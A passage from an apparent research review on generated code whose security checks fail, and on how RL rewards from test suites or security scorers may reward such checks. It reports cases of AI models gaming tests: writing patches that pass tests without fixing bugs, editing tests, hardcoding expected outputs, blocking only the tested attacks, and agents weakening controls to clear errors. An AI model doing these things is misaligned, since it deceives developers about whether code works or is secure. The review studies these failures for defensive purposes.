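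These figures are close to a failure rate per check, which studies of generated code don't provide. Of the 654 combinations with a sanitizer, 12% had the wrong one, and at least 3% were open to a full attack. Klein and colleagues judged close to 12% of sanitizers insecure, although they counted distinct functions rather than uses.

Conventional tools did badly on the same applications:

| Tool | No sanitizer (7 cases) | Wrong sanitizer (78 cases) |
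|---|---|---|
| PyT, a static taint tracker | 0 | 0 |
| Taint Mode for Python, a dynamic taint tracker | 7 | 0 |
| Acunetix, a commercial scanner | 4 | 0 |
| DjangoChecker | 7 | 78 |

PyT found nothing because it treats every value shown through a template as safe, even where a programmer has turned off Django's automatic escaping. The other two tools found only missing protections.

DjangoChecker can check only code that is executed, and applications took about 2.7 times as long to run with it. The researchers used a simple crawler, which reached between 34% and 84% of each application's Python code. For one application, Review Board, they also tried its own nearly 3,000 unit tests in place of the crawler. Coverage rose from 84% to 91%, but the tool found one incorrect sanitization instead of three, so running more code does not necessarily exercise more of the faulty paths.

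### Anota: stating who may do what

For an access check, no tool can look up the equivalent of B, because only the application's owner knows who may see which invoice. Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*, have a developer write that rule into the program as an annotation. This example adapts their notation to the invoice page:

```python
if may_view(user, invoice):
    EXECUTION.BLOCK(user.id != invoice.customer_id)
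    show(invoice)
```

The second line forbids the program to reach this point when the user is not the invoice's owner. If `may_view` wrongly returns true for another user, the program reaches that line and Anota reports a violation. Other annotations specify who may read or change a variable, which files and network addresses the code may use, and where a secret may not go. The prototype supports Python and enforces these rules with a modified interpreter and a separate monitor for the program's requests to the operating system.

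The tests still need hostile requests, which Wang and colleagues generate with a *fuzzer*, a program that produces large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers mainly detect crashes, and showing an invoice to the wrong customer doesn't cause one, so Anota turns each violation into a crash. In four deliberately vulnerable applications, the fuzzer found all 35 tested flaws with Anota. Without Anota it found none, even when the researchers gave it the inputs that trigger them.

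In a second experiment, one of the researchers annotated real projects that contained 47 known vulnerabilities, knowing only the type of each one. The fuzzer then found 43 of them. After about an hour of annotation per project, the team also found 22 new vulnerabilities in popular projects, 17 of which have received CVE numbers.

The evidence for access checks is weaker than these totals suggest. Anota missed four of the 47 known vulnerabilities, and three of those four were among the 11 that needed annotations about access to data or code. For one of the three, in Apache Superset, the researcher did not understand the permission system well enough to write a useful rule. Access annotations revealed only one of the 22 new vulnerabilities. Most of the others were secrets written to logs, unsafe uploads and code injection.

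A user study also showed that the rules are difficult to write. Eleven students annotated six applications they had never seen, and their annotations caught the target flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Only four of the 11 succeeded on an access-control flaw in changedetection.io, a program that watches websites for changes. Wang and colleagues say this kind of flaw is not an ideal target, because a developer who knows that a page needs protection can simply protect it. This objection is fair when the check is missing, but it applies less when the check is ineffective, because the developer believes the page is already protected and an annotation would test that belief.

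For vibe-coded applications, the harder problem is who would write the annotations, because users often never state their security rules. A model could write both the annotations and the code, but it might put the same misunderstanding into both. The tests would also have to make the permissions server fail before any annotation could reveal whether `may_view` fails open in an outage.

### Returning successful attacks to the coding agent

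Two systems from October 2026 run attacks while an agent is still working and tell it which ones succeeded. Their researchers evaluated both on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five languages. Neither system had access to CWEval's own functional and security tests.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that tests an agent's code by attacking it. After the agent has written its code, a model acting as attacker writes several short scripts, or probes, for each function that changed. Each probe calls the function with hostile input and records what happens, without stating what should happen. A verifier then looks for a crash or for one of 21 signs of a successful attack, such as a planted secret appearing in the output, and passes unclear cases to a language model. If an attack worked, the agent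 receives the input, the record and the reason, and tries again. The cycle runs for up to five rounds.

A badly written probe can make secure code look vulnerable, for example by replacing the function it should test or by leaking the planted secret itself. FALCON discards such probes, which made up 11% of the 24,515 probes in one experiment. If no probes are left for a program, FALCON records that there is no evidence instead of calling the program secure.

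Le and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, four kinds of feedback. The table compares how much each method's own security score rose over five rounds with how much the share of programs that passed CWEval's hidden tests rose, in percentage points:

| Feedback | Method's own score | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's records of successful attacks | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL's warnings | +5.0 | +6.7 |
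| A language model's opinion of the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written attack tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share of programs that both worked and resisted attack rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The last row shows the effect of weak tests. There the model had to both devise an attack and specify the correct result. When it specified the wrong result, the agent could pass the test without making the program safer. The 1.7-point drop is only two programs out of 119, so it is better read as no improvement than as harm.

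FALCON helped much less on SusVibes, the benchmark of tasks in established codebases. Averaged over three agents, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criterion rose by three to five percentage points for each of four models, and the best average was 25%. Finding an attack seems to be harder than recognizing one. Given CWEval's own attack inputs, the verifier was correct about 98% of the time. But when Le and colleagues ran FALCON's attacker on GPT-5.4's programs, it found an attack on 20% of tasks with one probe each and on 40% when allowed 10 to 20. A program that passes has therefore resisted only the attacks that the model generated. Detecting a bypassed permission check also depends on the task stating who is not allowed in, much as Anota depends on its annotations.

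*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) presents SecGent, a system in which a model writes the tests before any code exists. SecGent selects five CWE entries that seem relevant to the task. A testing agent uses them to write one functional test and one security test, which the system then freezes. A coding agent sees the same CWE entries but not the tests, and writes the program. If a test fails, the coding agent may attempt up to two repairs.

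Each version of the program gets a score (f, s), where f is 1 if the functional test passes, s is 1 if the security test passes, and either is 0 otherwise. A repair replaces the previous version only if it raises one of the two numbers and lowers neither. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) qualifies, but going to (0, 1) does not, because the program no longer passes the functional test.

With SecGent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure programs in 92.1% of attempts, compared with 81.2% from a plain request. Four smaller open models averaged 71.6%, up from about 52%. With the repair loop switched off and no tests run, Sonnet still reached 89.4%, so the CWE entries and their accompanying instructions account for about eight of the 11 points Sonnet gained.

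The repairs mainly fixed programs that did not work. Of the 291 repairs SecGent kept, 71 turned a failing program into a working, secure one, according to CWEval's tests. In 66 of those 71 cases, the original program had failed the functional tests. Only ten repairs made a program secure without also making it work.

Another 11 repairs turned a working, secure program into one that failed. Al Mamun and Uddin trace most of these to faulty tests. One task asked for a listing of a folder's contents, but the generated test wrongly required the list to include the folder's own name, so the agent added an invented entry to pass. In five cases the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour. In two others, the repair rejected every header value that contained a space, and the functional test did not catch this because it used only a value without one. SecGent kept all of these repairs because it relies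 on the generated tests to decide which repairs to accept.

### Mutation testing: breaking the check on purpose

Mutation testing can find weak tests before anyone relies on them. A developer makes a small deliberate change to the program, which produces a *mutant*, and runs the tests again. The suite has detected the change if any test fails, and the mutant has survived if they all pass. To examine security tests, the developer removes or weakens a protective call.

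Suppose `may_view` is correct and refuses everyone when the permissions server is down. This table shows how three tests respond to three mutants:

| Mutant | Customer opens own invoice | Customer requests someone else's | Request during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns true | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Checks only that the user is logged in | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Returns true when the server is down | Passes | Passes | Fails |

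A suite with only the first test would miss all three mutants. Adding the second test would catch a check that admits everyone, but only the third test can detect a check that fails open.

The method makes the same comparison as the working definition of an ineffective protection, but with the test suite in place of the attacker. A mutant can therefore survive because the tests never attempt the attack, because another check stops the attack first, or because the original check never made a difference to an attacker.

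A mutant that a test catches can be misleading too. If a developer changes the base64 `encrypt` function to return plain text and leaves `decrypt` alone, the usual test of encrypting and then decrypting a string will fail. It fails because the two functions no longer match, regardless of whether a thief could read the data. The result is evidence of protection only if the failing test checks that the code stops an attack.

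Mutation testing is an established way to assess tests for ordinary bugs, but results from applying it to security checks in generated code are hard to find. Al Mamun and Uddin propose a similar method as future work, running each generated security test on both a vulnerable and a corrected version of a program. A sound test would fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the corrected one. The network protocol programs in *When Talk Isn't Code* passed the public tests with or without an overlap check, which is close to an unplanned example of mutation testing.

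## Whether training on test suites rewards ineffective checks

When a test suite contains no attacks, training on it rewards a useless check as much as a working one. That alone does not mean models will learn to write more useless checks.

The argument that they might has four steps:

1. The reward for a program is the share of the tests that it passes.
2. Functional tests seldom contain attacks.
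3. A program with an ineffective check therefore scores the same as one with a working check.
4. A working check that wrongly rejects a valid input scores lower.

If all four are right, training on test suites does not penalize ineffective checks and can penalize real checks that are slightly wrong. It does not by itself reward a useless check more than no check, since neither interferes with honest users.

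### Three programs in one training group

In a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several programs for one task, and the training compares their scores. Each program has an *advantage*, which is its score r minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

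The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose the task is to send visitors a file from a folder of reports. One program opens whatever name it receives. Another calls a validator and ignores the answer. A third has a real check:

```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9]+\.pdf", name):
    abort(404)
```

This rule keeps visitors inside the folder, because a name made only of lowercase letters and digits before `.pdf` can't lead anywhere else. But it is slightly too strict, since it refuses a genuine report, `q3-sales.pdf`, which one of the ten functional tests requests. The last two columns add two attack tests, which request files outside the folder.

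| Program | Score out of 10 | Advantage | Score out of 12 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | +0.71 | 10 | −0.71 |
| Ineffective check | 10 | +0.71 | 10 | −0.71 |
| Real check, slightly too strict | 9 | −1.41 | 11 | +1.41 |

With functional tests alone, the mean reward is 9.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, and the only secure program has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Adding the attack tests reverses the signs of the advantages, so training makes the secure program more likely. In both cases, the program with the ineffective check has the same advantage as the program with no check.

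Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a small mistake here is penalized as much as a larger one. If the strict check had failed five functional tests instead of one, its advantage without the attack tests would still be −1.41. The penalty also grows when real checks are rare. In a group of eight where seven programs score 10 and one with a strict check scores 9, that program's advantage is −2.65. If the real check made no mistakes, every program would score 10 and the comparison would not change the model.

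Some training set-ups reward a program only if it passes every test. The two attack tests in the example would then help much less, because each of the three programs fails at least one of the 12 tests and would score zero. The real check would earn no reward until the model wrote a version that was both secure and correct.

Unlike functional tests, attack tests can also create an incentive to block only the attacks they contain. A program that refuses only the two file names in the attack tests would pass all 12 tests. In a group with the unprotected program and the strict check, its advantage would be +1.22, compared with 0 for the strict check and −1.22 for no check. An attacker could request a different file, so the check is ineffective by the working definition, yet it would earn the highest reward of the three. This can happen only if the model sees the attack tests or can guess what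 is in them.

### What the reward measures

Published experiments support the first step, though their reward rules vary. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the functional part of their reward as the fraction of tests passed, with a penalty of −1 for code that does not run. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded only programs that passed the whole suite. Neither rule rewards anything the tests leave out. Companies that train commercial models may add other terms to the reward, such as a security score, so the first step describes a common design but may not apply to every model.

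There is strong evidence that functional tests miss attacks, at least in code with known vulnerabilities. In Le and colleagues' experiments with FALCON, the system that attacks an agent's code, the OpenCode agent with GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93.01% of the 186 SusVibes tasks and the security standard on 28.49%. A reward based on the functional tests would therefore have counted a program as a success on at least 120 tasks where it failed the security tests.

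Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, examined repairs instead of new code. They collected 112 past security-related bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and had an agent try to fix each one. Every repair then went through four phases:

- a build, to see whether the program still compiles
- a crash test, which runs the input known to trigger the bug ten times
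- the project's existing regression tests, which check that older features still work
- the developers' tests, which the project's own programmers added when they fixed the bug

| Model | Passed crash test | Passed existing tests | Passed developers' tests | Passed crash test, failed developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
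| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

The existing tests are the closest of these to an ordinary training reward, and nearly every repair passed them. With Sonnet 4.0, 109 of the 112 repairs passed the existing tests, but only 87 passed the crash test. At least 22 programs therefore passed their project's own tests while the known bug could still be triggered. With Opus 4.7, that minimum falls to five because the model fixed more of the bugs, not because the existing tests got better at detecting them.

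Both datasets probably exaggerate the problem for everyday tasks. They consist of vulnerabilities that people found in real projects, and the projects' tests had presumably missed most of them when the code was new.

### Wrong programs that earn the reward

The third step follows from the first two. How often real training tasks accept wrong programs is a separate question. The most detailed evidence on it comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which first appeared in June and reached its third version in November.

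Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, each with tests and a reference fix. For each task, a language model acting as the attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches, discarded those that passed by copying the reference fix, and compared the other passing patches with that fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix.

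With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs. Because a patch can behave differently without being wrong, Rajan also gives a stricter figure, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, which counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. All 49 tasks came from two projects, and the attacker was trying to cheat, so the figures show what the tests allow but are weak evidence of how often a model in training would write such patches.

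Rajan next examined published results from 134 coding systems. On average, their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because some tasks were so hard that the attacker found no passing patch of any kind, and such tasks could never count as hackable. When Rajan instead marked all 32 tasks that the attacker had passed, including those where it had only found the correct fix, the gap was similar, at 27.1 points. After pooling three runs of the attacker, Rajan still found a modest effect of weak tests (p = 0.014).

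Rajan's audit of existing training data bears more directly on what models learn. The developers of SWE-smith, a system for producing coding tasks, trained an open model on 5,016 records of agents at work and then released them. They had kept each record because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of the patches that differed in text from the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. The rate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews are accepted. Similar checks gave 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a third, though no person labelled any of the cases in the audit.

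Two of the wrong fixes concern security. In one, an endpoint that issues OAuth tokens no longer checks for an encrypted connection or for the signature method, so the protection is missing. In the other, a setting is named for keeping a cookie from reaching every subdomain of a website, but the cookie reaches them all anyway. This appears to be an ineffective protection that entered a model's training data because it passed the tests. It is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

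Adding better tests is difficult. Rajan had a model write tests to catch the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. An attack test with that kind of mistake would penalize the program it was supposed to reward.

### When a working check loses

A check that is too strict loses reward only if some test uses a valid input that it rejects. Le, Shi and Xing illustrate this with `range`, a PHP function that crashed on certain mixtures of argument types. The developers' fix stopped the crash and still let programs combine a number with a numeral stored as text, as PHP intends. A more defensive fix also stops the crash but rejects that combination. Both fixes pass PHP's older tests. The defensive one fails only the new test the developers wrote for this bug.

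With the older suite as the reward signal, the excessive strictness would therefore not reduce the reward. Thorough functional tests make the fourth step more likely to apply, because they cover more unusual valid inputs. A larger suite without attacks could therefore penalize real checks more, while still not penalizing useless ones.

The `range` example also affects how to read the table of repairs. The last column includes both repairs that left the underlying fault in place and working defences that were too strict, so its total is not the number of ineffective protections.

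Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, give a rough idea of how often a working defence fails functional tests. They had ten models repair 230 known vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, then ran an exploit and functional tests on each result. Of the 478 patches that stopped the exploit, 66, or about one in seven, failed the functional tests. These failures ranged from 2 for OpenAI's o3 to 12 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of these patches may have broken an unrelated feature instead of rejecting valid input. Either way, a reward based on functional tests would have ranked them below a patch that left the vulnerability open but kept every feature working, such as one that only added a check that does nothing.

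Most patches in that experiment did not stop the exploit. The best of the 13 systems, three of which were agents, fully repaired 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in a much smaller set, where the best of 12 models stopped the original exploit in 5 of 23 cases. Both studies used models from 2025, so their success rates are out of date.

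Agents also face something like this pressure outside training, since they sometimes weaken a control to clear an error when working on real projects. Training could make this habit permanent. Le, Shi and Xing warn that when developers train a model on records that passed a benchmark, the model learns from each false pass to write similar superficial patches.

They also warn about the opposite mistake, in which the grading system fails a fix that works. One agent fixed a vulnerability in Fiber, a web framework, and extended the existing test to cover the fix. When the grading system tried to add the developers' test to the same file, it hit a conflict and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a single run of an earlier set-up. A model trained on those grades could learn that writing security tests lowers its score. Le, Shi and Xing did not train a model on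 grades with either kind of mistake, so both warnings are predictions.

### Models that game their tests

Most research on reward hacking in code is about cheating to pass a test that the program would otherwise fail. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, as covering models that edit the tests, redefine operators or write the expected output into the program. Some of the SWE-smith records that Rajan judged wrong contain cheating like this. One patch makes an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another detects the test's random numbers and returns answers from a prepared table.

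An ineffective check can pass functional tests without gaming them. Gaming becomes relevant once the suite contains attacks. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 try to cheat on SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it. The tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches implemented a security option called `--untrusted-args` that rejects only the two arguments used in the tests, much like the program in the worked example that refused two file names. A current model can therefore write such a check, and a real test suite can accept it. But the model was looking for a way to cheat, so this case is not evidence that training leads models to write such checks unprompted.

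A monitor that reads the code might catch some of this. Deshpande and colleagues tested language models on detecting reward hacking in 517 artificial records of coding sessions, which covered 54 kinds of hack and included 249 honest sessions. The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it judged each one alone. Models had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code. A useless check would probably be among the harder ones, because recognizing it requires understanding the attack it should stop. Current models may well do better than GPT-5.2.

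Models that learn to hack rewards in coding can also go on to misbehave in other ways, according to a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Zhang and Rajan both cite. Zhang points out that a wrong program that happens to pass weak tests doesn't involve the cheating behind that result. The same is presumably true of a useless check that a model writes without trying to cheat.

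### What changes during training

A search found no studies that count ineffective protections in a model's code before and after reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with unit tests as the only reward, for comparison with their own method. They then tested the models on two sets of new tasks, one about database queries and one covering 17 types of weakness. They counted a program as secure if their static detector found no vulnerability in it.

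| Model size | Working, database tasks | Secure, database tasks | Secure, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 36% → 14% |
| 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 34% → 28% |
| 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 39% → 35% |

Training on unit tests made the programs work more often but left almost none of them secure on the database tasks. For the largest model, the number of secure programs on the database tasks fell from 75 of 85 to 5. On the mixed tasks, it fell only from 64 to 57 of 164.

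The collapse on database tasks is larger than the four-step argument predicts. If the tests neither rewarded nor penalized SQL injection, there would be no obvious reason for all three models to move so far in the same direction. Security also conflicted little with passing the tests. When Yao and colleagues added their detector to the reward, the largest model's programs were secure on every database task and worked on 86% of them, almost as many as with unit tests alone. Assembling a query from pieces of text may be the easiest way for a small model to get a correct answer, which would help explain the collapse, but the experiment does not test this.

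The detector's score combines missing and ineffective protection. A model that stops using parameterized queries has most likely removed its defence rather than replaced it with an ineffective one. This result therefore supports a concern about training on tests alone, but mainly about missing protection.

Zhang isolated the effect of weak tests more carefully, although not for security. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a separate set of about a hundred per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analyses in advance.

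The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and found that about 48% were wrong. For the rest, either the tests were at fault or the program was not proven wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks than the comparison model, and the statistical analysis made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model had written the same wrong answers before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

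The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhang's weak tests still measured correctness, only less thoroughly, so a model could raise its score by getting better at the task. The unit tests that Yao and colleagues used may not have measured security at all. Leaving a property untested could matter more than testing it less thoroughly, which would be a problem for protective code. Both experiments used small models on short tasks, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

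### Imitation as a rival explanation

The rival explanation, considered earlier, is that models imitate the human code they learned from before RL. That code includes defences that failed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention incomplete security fixes in three well-known Python projects: Django, the YAML reader PyYAML and the image library Pillow.

Zhang's finding that the errors were there before training fits this explanation. It also suggests that the two explanations are compatible, with imitation supplying the useless checks and a reward based on functional tests failing to remove them. The two are also hard to separate in existing code because people's code usually has to pass functional tests before release, so the examples that models imitate may already contain useless checks that those tests missed.

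Researchers could tell them apart by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. One copy would get only functional tests, and another would get functional tests plus attacks. A third would get the same functional tests plus as many extra ones as there were attacks, to rule out an effect of the suite's size. The researchers would then find the protective calls in programs that each copy and the original model wrote for new tasks, and attack every call.

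| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All four models write ineffective checks equally often | Imitation explains them, and the reward makes little difference |
| They are common in the original model and become rarer only after training with attacks | Imitation supplies them, and functional tests tolerate them |
| They become more common after training on functional tests | The reward adds to the problem |

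The attacks in the final test would have to differ from those in training, or a check that blocked only the training attacks would count as working. Researchers would also have to count working checks and programs with no check. The share of checks that are ineffective could rise simply because strict but working ones had disappeared, as the fourth step predicts. The number of ineffective checks could also fall because the model had stopped writing checks, which is a real possibility given the database results from Yao and colleagues.

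## Rewards that include a security score

When Yao and colleagues added their static detector to the reward, the largest model's programs passed that detector on every database task. This training teaches a model to write code that the detector accepts as secure, so the result doesn't show whether the programs would have resisted an attack.

A common form of the reward is a weighted average:

r = (1 − λ) × f + λ × s

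Here f is the share of functional tests passed, s is the security score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much security counts. The illustrative table below uses λ = 0.5 and compares functional tests alone with two security scorers, one that accepts any sanitizer with a familiar name and one that runs an attack the useless sanitizer fails to stop.

| Program | Functional tests alone | With the name-based scorer | With the attack |
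|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useless sanitizer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Working sanitizer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working sanitizer that fails one functional test in ten | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the name-based scorer, code with the useless sanitizer gets twice the reward of code with no sanitizer, and slightly more than code with a working sanitizer that is too strict. A security score can therefore encourage useless checks, which functional tests alone do not. Taint trackers are vulnerable to this because they treat the sanitizers on their lists as effective.

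### A static analyzer as the scorer

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. The reward was 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a free scanner for Python. The functional score gave partial credit for valid Python, running without an error, and printing something, because a small model seldom passes a whole test.

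The pilot compared four versions of the model on 20 new problems. Bandit found no issues in any output, so every program received the full 0.4 for security. Training depends on differences between rewards, so a score that is the same for every program has no effect. The security score could have had some effect if Bandit reported issues during training, but the pilot gives no evidence of this. Contest problems are also poorly suited to teaching security, since a typical program reads some numbers and prints an answer.

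A second problem is that much of this "clean" code was broken, and a scanner finds little to report in code it can't parse. Depending on the version, 40% to 85% of outputs were not valid Python. The average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41 for all four versions, so nearly all of it came from the security score. Sijwali and Saha had seen a similar pattern in three larger models before training. StarCoder2-7B had the highest clean rate, 99.7%, but wrote valid Python only 20.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-6.7B had the lowest clean rate, 96.3%, and wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time.

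### A learned detector as the scorer

Analyzers also have practical drawbacks. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that analyzers cover a fixed list of weaknesses, are slow when training produces thousands of programs per step, and often need code that compiles. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, reports that running the code often gives no reliable signal of vulnerabilities, or only a weak one. Wu and colleagues' system, SecCoderX, instead uses a language model trained to recognize vulnerable code.

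The researchers started with public collections of real code that record whether each sample is vulnerable and which CWE entry applies. GPT-4.1 wrote out the reasoning behind each label, covering what the code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each is present. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this reasoning, then trained it with RL that rewarded correct verdicts. When the finished detector scores a program, it also receives the type of weakness that the task is likely to provoke, so it only has to check for that type.

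Across four test sets, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Its overall score was slightly better than GPT-4.1's. It could be especially prone to missing useless checks. Many of the samples show code before and after a security fix, and most of these fixes add code, such as a condition or an error handler. A detector trained on them could come to associate an added check with safety even when the check doesn't work. Pairs of programs that differ only in whether the check works could be used to test this.

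SecCoderX runs no functional tests during training. It compares each new program with the one that the untrained model wrote for the same task, using this reward:

r = format + v + l + v × l × (1 + a)

- The format term is 1 if the answer has the usual markers around its code, and 0 otherwise.
- v is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- l is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
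- a measures how closely the program's structure matches the original, from 0 to 1.

The length term is there because an empty program contains no vulnerability. These examples, with invented values for a, show how it works:

| Program | v | l | a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, in the right format | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Insecure original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure program with a new structure | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
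| Original plus one line that satisfies the detector | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 7.9 |

The empty program loses because the last part of the formula multiplies its high security score by a negative length score. The format term doesn't help, since an empty answer can have the right markers. Nothing in the formula prevents the outcome in the last row if the added line is useless. The reward favours small additions such as a one-line check, so whether a useless check is rewarded depends on the detector.

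Wu and colleagues report that SecCoderX raised their combined measure of security and function by about 10%. That gain is relative. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over two benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. On one of the two, a language model judged whether the code worked. The other, CWEval, runs both functional and security tests, and there the results were mixed:

| Model | Combined score on CWEval before | After |
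|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% | 34.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote secure programs for 46 of the 119 tasks, up from 40, but its functional score fell by four points. It still did much better than with two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, which reduced its average over both benchmarks to about 20%, mostly because its code worked less often.

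The researchers also retrained the model with parts of the reward removed. Without the length term, security fell by 5.7 points but the functional score rose slightly, so the experiment doesn't show that this term prevented empty programs. The comparison of structure may have been enough to prevent them. Without that comparison, the functional score fell by 5.6 points.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the signal more precise in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* by rewarding individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time. Training can then reinforce the few lines that matter for security. But if the scorer doesn't distinguish working lines from ineffective ones that resemble them, token-level rewards will also reinforce the ineffective lines more precisely.

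### Audits of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

Three older methods, none of which uses RL on test suites, show how badly a scanner can misjudge an attempt to make generated code secure. SVEN steers the model towards secure code by putting learned values in front of the prompt. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on a curated set of security examples. PromSec comes closest to training against a scanner, because it repairs code and rewrites the prompt until the scanner finds nothing or the attempts run out.

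*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* compared them on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks whose unit tests check function and security together. The percentages are shares of all the programs that each method should have produced:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Secure and functional in unit tests | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
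| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

The audit also gives "consensus" rates for programs that passed the unit tests and satisfied three other judges. These rates are 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, all higher than the unit-test rates. That is impossible, because adding requirements can't increase the number of programs that meet them all. The unit-test rates are the safer figures.

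Broken code accounts for much of the gap between CodeQL's results and the tests' results. In one task, PromSec had to write a function called `create_private_key`. It produced a script that generates a strong key but never defines the function, so the tests had nothing to call. The script also prints the private key, which is poor practice. Only the 26.7% of PromSec's programs that ran and failed a test could contain ineffective protections, and that group includes programs with ordinary functional mistakes.

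An independent study found a simpler explanation for many of the failures, which is that the methods removed the vulnerable code instead of repairing it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) tested the same three methods and a fourth, CodeGuard+, which changes how a model chooses each token. They inspected 183 programs that had stopped working when one of the methods was applied to the model DeepSeek-Coder. The method had removed the vulnerable code in 143 of them, and the scanners had missed a vulnerability in only eight. This suggests that deletion was far more common than a convincing but useless check, although the sample excluded any program that still worked after a useless check was added.

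Dai and colleagues also found that CodeQL rated nearly all the code secure, including code from the unmodified models. Used as a reward, that score would vary almost as little as Bandit's did in SecureCodeRL. The researchers read 44 programs themselves and found that three static analyzers had each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models instead raised false alarms in nearly half of the cases.

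In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), the group behind the first audit, ask whether such methods teach "genuine security reasoning" or only hide vulnerabilities by matching patterns in the text. The audits are good evidence that these methods don't teach such reasoning, since deleting a feature takes little understanding of its risks. They are weaker evidence that the models learned to imitate protective code. Showing that would require finding the checks that the methods added and attacking them. The models in the first audit, which include CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, are also several generations old, and a stronger model may be able to repair code that they would delete.

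### Exploit tests as the scorer

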